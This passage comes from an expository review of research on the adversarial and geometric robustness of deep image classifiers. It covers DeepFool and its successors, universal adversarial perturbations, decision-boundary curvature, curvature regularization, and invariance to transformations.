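| Baseline | 1.26% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| With dropout | 0.88% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| With shifted training images | 1.04% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
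| With a spatial transformer | 0.93% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the test error by almost a third but barely changed the score. Shifting a tenth of the training images at random gave a higher test error than dropout but a much better score. The best version contained a spatial transformer, an extra component that estimates how to straighten an image before the network classifies it.

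Fawzi and Frossard divided each ImageNet image into cells and smoothly distorted each cell in a slightly different way. The robustness scores were 0.62 for VGG-CNN-S, 0.67 for GoogLeNet, and 0.68 for both VGG-16 and VGG-19. Because VGG-CNN-S had the lowest score and has the fewest layers, they concluded that depth improves robustness. They also concluded that the networks are only mildly robust.

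Both conclusions need more support than these numbers give. Fawzi and Frossard proved that M images are enough to estimate the global score to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

M ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

They used 200 images for ImageNet, which guarantees only that their estimates are within about ±0.10 at 95 per cent probability. That margin is larger than the difference between the networks. They add that, if the probabilities of the nuisances don't depend on the image, the number of images times the number of nuisances per image can replace M. This can't be right in general, because even a million distortions of one image give no information about the others. They also give no score for undistorted images. GoogLeNet mislabelled 31.3 per cent of those in the DeepFool experiments, so ordinary errors may account for much of the gap between 0.67 and 1.

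The second half of the method searches for weak spots. If a classifier is good, random nuisances rarely cause an error, and drawing them blindly wastes time. Fawzi and Frossard therefore used the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends most of its time where the product

(probability of the nuisance) × (1 − confidence in the correct label)

is large. From its current nuisance, the walk proposes a slightly different one. It always accepts the proposal if the product is larger there, and if the product is half as large it accepts with probability one half. The result is a varied collection of likely and harmful nuisances for one image.

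The walk found failures even in the best MNIST network, which had two hidden layers and a spatial transformer and scored 0.96 for mild transformations. Small changes to a handwritten 2 made this network label it 7, 8 or 3. On ImageNet, some errors were understandable, such as labeling a white wolf an arctic fox or a Samoyed dog when the distortion altered its nose. Others were not, such as labeling a slightly distorted lampshade a sea slug or a necklace.

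Fawzi and Frossard tested occlusions by covering parts of photographs with three black rectangles and giving them to VGG-Face, a network that recognises celebrities. Fairly small rectangles made the network label a photograph of Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn. A rectangle over the nose often changed the label, which suggests that the network relies on noses. They report only selected examples, with no overall score, so the results show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

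### How close the measurements come to the true robustness

DeepFool gives only upper limits on robustness, and better searches have since lowered them. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 search methods, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. A method scores 100 per cent if, for every image, it matches the shortest perturbation found by any method. On CIFAR-10, two library versions of DeepFool scored 41 and 32 per cent for Euclidean length, against 93 per cent for the best methods. DeepFool takes little computation, and one of these versions used only about a quarter of the passes that the best methods needed. The implementation also affects how often DeepFool fails. The weaker version failed to change the label of 15 per cent of the images, while the other failed on just over 1 per cent.

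Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, identified two reasons for the gap. The shortest perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. DeepFool often overshoots the boundary, and many of its perturbations still change the label when shortened by several per cent. Its direction can also be wrong. It was nearly right on a small LeNet but typically about 80 degrees off on a ResNet-18, a deeper network.

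SuperDeepFool adds one operation to DeepFool. When DeepFool reaches the boundary, SuperDeepFool keeps only the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary at that point, then runs DeepFool again from the resulting image. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, this reduced the median perturbation from 0.31 to 0.09 but increased the number of gradient computations per image from 23 to 37.

DeepFool thus made this network look more than three times as robust as it was. The 2015 ImageNet robustness scores may also be too high, which would strengthen the conclusion that those networks were fragile. Comparisons between networks are less reliable, because the error varies from network to network.

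Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles from seven attack methods, not including DeepFool. For each image, an ensemble kept the shortest perturbation that any of its methods found. The researchers tested 30 networks designed to be robust and plotted the share of images that each still classified correctly as the perturbations grew. They also compared the ensembles with AutoAttack, the standard collection of four attacks, on 13 networks that they had not used to build the ensembles. By AttackBench's measure, the largest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks when perturbations were measured by Euclidean length, and on 10 when they were measured by the largest pixel change.

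Their distances are still upper limits, and guaranteeing robustness would require proving that no smaller perturbation exists. All seven methods also follow gradients, so a network with misleading gradients can appear more robust than it is.

Scionis and colleagues found that robustness rankings depend heavily on the choice of measure. When AutoAttack generated the perturbations and Euclidean length measured their size, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places as that size varied. The network that ranked first for the largest pixel change was in the bottom half for the other three measures (Euclidean length, the sum of all pixel changes and the number of changed pixels). Even the best of the ten ImageNet networks classified only 54 per cent of the images correctly when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255.

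None of these later comparisons includes the rotations, shifts and occlusions that Fawzi and Frossard studied. A high rank in such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that a network recognises a tilted or partly hidden object, which has to be measured separately. Scionis and colleagues suggest extending their benchmark to include patches and changes to an image's content.

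## How later work on decision boundaries used and tested the thesis

Fawzi's co-authors made the clearest use of the thesis's results. In their papers, they applied DeepFool, the √(d/m) law and Manitest's path length to determine the shape of a deep network's decision boundary near real images. Other groups also studied decision boundaries, but their work is often less closely related to the thesis.

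### One perturbation for most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that changes the labels of most images. They released the paper in October 2016, two months before the thesis defence, and presented it at CVPR in 2017. It is therefore parallel work, although it relies on two results that are also in the thesis.

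A perturbation v is universal if it is no longer than a chosen limit ξ and

P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the share of images that may keep their labels. The search starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever adding v leaves an image's label unchanged, DeepFool finds the shortest extra step that changes it, and the algorithm adds this step to v. If v is now longer than ξ, the algorithm shrinks it back to the limit.

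For each of six ImageNet networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images to compute a single perturbation that could be added to any image. It changed no pixel value by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. On 50,000 other images, the perturbations changed between 78 and 94 per cent of the labels the networks assigned. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 training images, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still changed more than 30 per cent of the labels. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks.

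A universal perturbation with 4 per cent of the Euclidean length of a typical image changed 85 per cent of CaffeNet's labels, while random noise of the same length changed 10 per cent. Fawzi and colleagues reported in their 2017 review that random noise has to be about ten times as long as a universal perturbation to change 90 per cent of labels. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation is about 15 times as long as DeepFool's average perturbation for a single image.

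Universal perturbations are much shorter than the random noise needed to change a label, so the boundary's orientations near different images must be related. The shortest route from an image to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of that route gives the boundary's orientation near the image. If the orientations near different images were unrelated, a direction that worked for one image would be no better than a random direction for the next. The best universal perturbation would then be about as long as the random noise, which by the thesis's law is √d times as long as the adversarial perturbation.

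To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest routes to the decision boundary for many images and found that most of them lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Adding a random vector from the 100 leading directions to new images changed 38 per cent of their labels, against 10 per cent for ordinary random noise of the same length. Shared orientation therefore explains part of the effect, but 38 per cent is still far below 85 per cent.

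Retraining VGG-F on images that included universal perturbations helped only a little. After five passes through the training images, a new universal perturbation could still change 76.2 per cent of labels, down from 93.7 per cent. After a second round of retraining, the share was 80 per cent.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

The thesis's curvature condition uses a single number, κ, set by the most curved point on the boundary. Two papers from May 2017 instead measured curvature separately in each direction.

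Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, studied two networks trained on CIFAR-10, LeNet and Network in Network. For each of 1,000 images, they took the nearest point on the boundary and calculated how much the boundary bends there along a direction v:

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖).

F is the difference between the scores of the two classes that meet at the boundary, ∇F is its gradient, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The boundary bends towards the image where the curvature is positive and away from it where the curvature is negative. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which leaves 3,071 independent directions along the boundary. The curvature was close to zero in the large majority of these directions and substantial in a few.

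Those few directions are largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues estimated them from 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved strongly along them near other images. They then projected several kinds of perturbation onto the 200 leading shared directions. Adversarial perturbations kept 64 per cent of their length on LeNet and 60 per cent on Network in Network. Random noise kept 25 per cent, as the thesis's projection argument predicts (√(200/3072) ≈ 0.25). The difference between two photographs kept about 10 per cent.

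These measurements help explain why the √(d/m) law fits deep networks better than its curvature condition would suggest. On average, the curvature along a random direction equals the mean curvature over all the independent directions. If 200 of the 3,071 directions had curvature c and the rest had none, this mean would be 0.065c. The thesis's condition requires c itself to be very small, but random noise lies mostly along the flat directions. This explanation is after the fact. Fawzi and colleagues did not cite the semi-random paper in this study or prove a version of the theorem that uses mean curvature.

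Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) drew directly on the thesis's mathematics in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. They used the semi-random paper's lemma on the projection of random vectors to prove when universal perturbations exist. They measured lengths in units of the image's distance to the decision boundary, which they assumed to be the same for every image.

A first analysis treated the decision boundary near each image as flat. If the shortest perturbations that reach the boundary lie almost within a subspace of dimension m, a single perturbation with a length of order √m can change the predicted label of most images, provided it may be either added to or subtracted from each one. Random noise needs a length of order √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. But for deep networks m is usually larger than the number of classes, so this bound is too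 high to explain how short universal perturbations are.

With a curved boundary the limit can be much lower. Suppose that near almost every image the boundary has a positive curvature of at least κ along the directions of a shared subspace of dimension m. Then there is a perturbation that fails on at most a share δ of the images and has a length of at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ.

The second term reflects how far a perturbation parallel to the boundary must go to cross it. The perturbation never crosses a flat boundary, but it crosses one that bends towards the image after a distance of about 1/√κ. For m = 50, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the whole expression is about 6.6, so a single perturbation less than seven times as long as the adversarial one would change the labels of 90 per cent of images. If some directions in the subspace lack the required curvature, the guaranteed share is lower.

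The theorem also implies that perturbations can be found by drawing random vectors from the curved subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that subspace for LeNet from 100 images. Random vectors from it changed nearly 85 per cent of the labels on new images, although they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to change most labels. The original algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images. The result suggests that retraining had helped so little because a network that learns to withstand some directions in the subspace is still vulnerable to others.

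Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented this as a correction to earlier explanations, including two from papers the thesis was based on. Fawzi and his coauthors had attributed fragility to "low flexibility" in 2015 and assumed nearly flat boundaries in 2016. The new theorem conflicts with that work less than it seems to, because it concerns universal perturbations, and the √(d/m) law needs the boundary to be flat only in the directions that random noise typically takes.

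### Curvature as a target for training

If curvature makes networks fragile, reducing it should make them more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tested this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), a paper for CVPR 2019. They began with adversarial training, in which they trained a ResNet-18 further on images perturbed by DeepFool. Afterward, its boundaries looked flatter in cross-sections, and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, was much less curved around each image.

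They then derived a relation between curvature and robustness by approximating the loss near an image with a quadratic function. Let g be the gradient of the loss, ν its largest curvature, and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes. The shortest perturbation r∗ satisfies

‖r∗‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

If ‖g‖ and c are both 1, this lower limit is 0.33 when ν = 12, 0.5 when ν = 4 and close to 1 when ν is close to zero. The limit is exact when the gradient points in the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between these two directions averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it.

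To find out whether low curvature produces robustness or merely accompanies it, they replaced the adversarial images with a penalty. Their method, CURE, minimises

ℓ(x) + γ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, γ sets the weight of the penalty, h is a small step size, and z is a unit vector built from the signs of the gradient. The penalty is large if the gradient changes a lot over a short step, as it does on a strongly curved surface. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack of 20 steps may change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

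| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under attack | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, under attack | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE's robustness as "on par with adversarial training" in the abstract and "slightly worse" in the text. It is 7.4 points lower on one network and 4.4 on the other. They suggest that their quadratic approximation may leave out some effects of adversarial training, or that their settings were not the best. CURE needs fewer gradient computations, two per training step compared with about ten for adversarial training with a strong adversary. Its robustness also held up against longer attacks and against one that doesn't use gradients, so the penalty wasn't just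 hiding the gradients from the attacker.

The experiment is good evidence that lowering curvature produces much of the robustness that adversarial training gives, but a flat boundary isn't necessarily safe. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review that Moosavi-Dezfooli co-wrote, points out that an image's robustness depends on its distance to the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. In the thesis's own example of striped images, the linear classifier has a flat boundary and is still extremely fragile.

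Rectified linear units cause difficulty here too, because the second derivatives of the scores are zero except at the edges between linear pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured how the gradient changes over a finite step, and the result depends on the step size.

### Geometric invariance on ImageNet

In *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017), Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard kept Manitest's definition of invariance but replaced its slow grid search with ManiFool, which they presented at CVPR in 2018. Their work came from the same laboratory as the thesis and used it directly. Fawzi was not an author, but they thank him for discussions.

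ManiFool follows the gradient, as DeepFool does, but keeps only the part that corresponds to a permitted transformation. It applies a small transformation, recomputes the gradient and repeats this until the label changes. On MNIST, with shifts, rotations and changes of scale combined, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest took 29.5, with almost equal average scores of 1.26 and 1.25. For shifts alone, ManiFool was hardly faster, and its average score was 1.68 compared with 1.54 for Manitest, so it had missed smaller transformations that Manitest found.

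The greater speed let Kanbak and colleagues test ImageNet networks on 5,000 images. Within the VGG and ResNet families, deeper networks were more invariant, as the thesis had found for small networks. This pattern did not always hold across families, since ResNet-18 was less invariant than the shallower VGG-16.

They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on ManiFool's transformed images. One extra pass raised its invariance score from 1.13 to 1.78. The score was 1.55 after an extra pass with random transformations of similar size, and 1.10 after one with the original images. After five passes on ManiFool's images, accuracy on ordinary test images was 0.6 per cent lower.

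### A limit for every classifier

The upper limits in the thesis apply to particular families of classifiers, such as linear ones. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, presented at NeurIPS, removed that restriction by making an assumption about the images instead. They assume that a function g, the generator, produces every image from a list z of k random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change to z changes the image only a little:

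‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖),

where ω is an increasing function. If no class contains more than half of the images, every classifier satisfies

P(robustness at x ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2).

The proof uses a property of the normal distribution in many dimensions. If a region contains half of the probability, most of the remaining points lie close to it. Most images are therefore close to a different class, whatever regions a classifier assigns to its classes.

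In the simplest case, ω(t) = Lt for a constant L, and at least 80 per cent of images have a robustness of 2L or less. If the images are scaled to be about as long as z, their typical length is √k. With L = 1, a perturbation of length 2 is 20 per cent of an image's length for k = 100 and 2 per cent for k = 10,000. A smooth generator with many inputs thus makes every classifier fragile, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, no such generator can describe natural images.

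The limit is still far above the robustness that networks achieve, so the theorem doesn't rule out large improvements or explain why current networks are as fragile as they are. For CIFAR-10, with a generator of 100 inputs, it implies that a quarter of images have a robustness of at most 10 per cent of an image's length. The corresponding figure for an adversarially trained network was 0.2 per cent.

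### Whether the thesis set an agenda

The doctoral thesis closest to Fawzi's is Moosavi Dezfooli's *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019). It covers universal perturbations and curvature, but also their joint work on DeepFool and semi-random noise. Because the two theses share this work, the second is weak evidence that the first influenced anyone. Apostolos Modas, who wrote a later EPFL thesis, was another co-author of the 2020 review, in which curvature and universal perturbations are still central. The subject evidently remained active in the laboratory after Fawzi left.

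Fawzi and colleagues ended their 2017 review with a list of open problems, which is a better test. They asked which operations or weights make a network sensitive to universal perturbations, and why perturbations made for one network often work on another. They also asked whether boundaries are mostly flat because of the training method or because of piecewise linear activation functions, and whether any points lie far from the boundary.

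Fawzi partly answered the question about transfer. In the 2018 paper on arbitrary classifiers, he and his co-authors proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share small perturbations for most images, under the same assumption of a smooth generator. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) addresses flatness with a formula for the curvature of boundaries in piecewise linear networks, which are made of flat pieces. The curvature is the angle between neighbouring pieces, and it tends to be greater where few of the network's units are active. This shows where the boundaries bend, but not whether training or the activation function keeps the bends small.

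Some outside groups knew the EPFL work. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, cite the semi-random paper, the 2017 review and the analysis of universal perturbations. They found that the loss is strongly curved along its gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in turn relied on this finding to choose the direction for CURE's penalty.

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), by another group, tested the claim in *Classification regions* that each class occupies one connected region. Fawzi and colleagues had looked for paths between 1,000 pairs of images with the same label in each of three settings, and always found one that stayed within the class. The 2019 researchers drew straight lines between all the correctly classified test images of ships. They found that 89 per cent of the lines stayed within the ship class,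 and that chains of these lines connected every pair of images. The result supports the claim for one more class and network. But the researchers also concluded from the region's shape that linear approximations to the boundary are inadequate, even though the direction from such an approximation often gave a good estimate of the distance to the boundary.

Connected regions may partly result from a network's design. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) includes a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues about when this happens. Every region is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it and the weights and activation function meet certain conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to networks with rectified linear units, so it doesn't explain the results for the ImageNet networks.

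Two later papers also study curvature, though it is less clear that either began with the EPFL papers. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent the loss of robustness that often occurs late in adversarial training. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows how to compute an upper bound on a network's curvature from the curvature of its layers. It uses this bound to guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label, a guarantee CURE does not offer.

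*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed that tests with random noise can miss adversarial weaknesses even when the margin between the images and the boundary is small. It concluded that adding random noise is an inefficient way to find or remove these weaknesses, which agrees with the thesis's √(d/m) law relating robustness to random and adversarial noise.

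Universal perturbations have spread furthest. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists versions for speech recognition, speaker recognition and text classification. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) cites the 2017 analysis of the theory behind them, under its later title, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*. Both are signs of the group's influence more than the thesis's.
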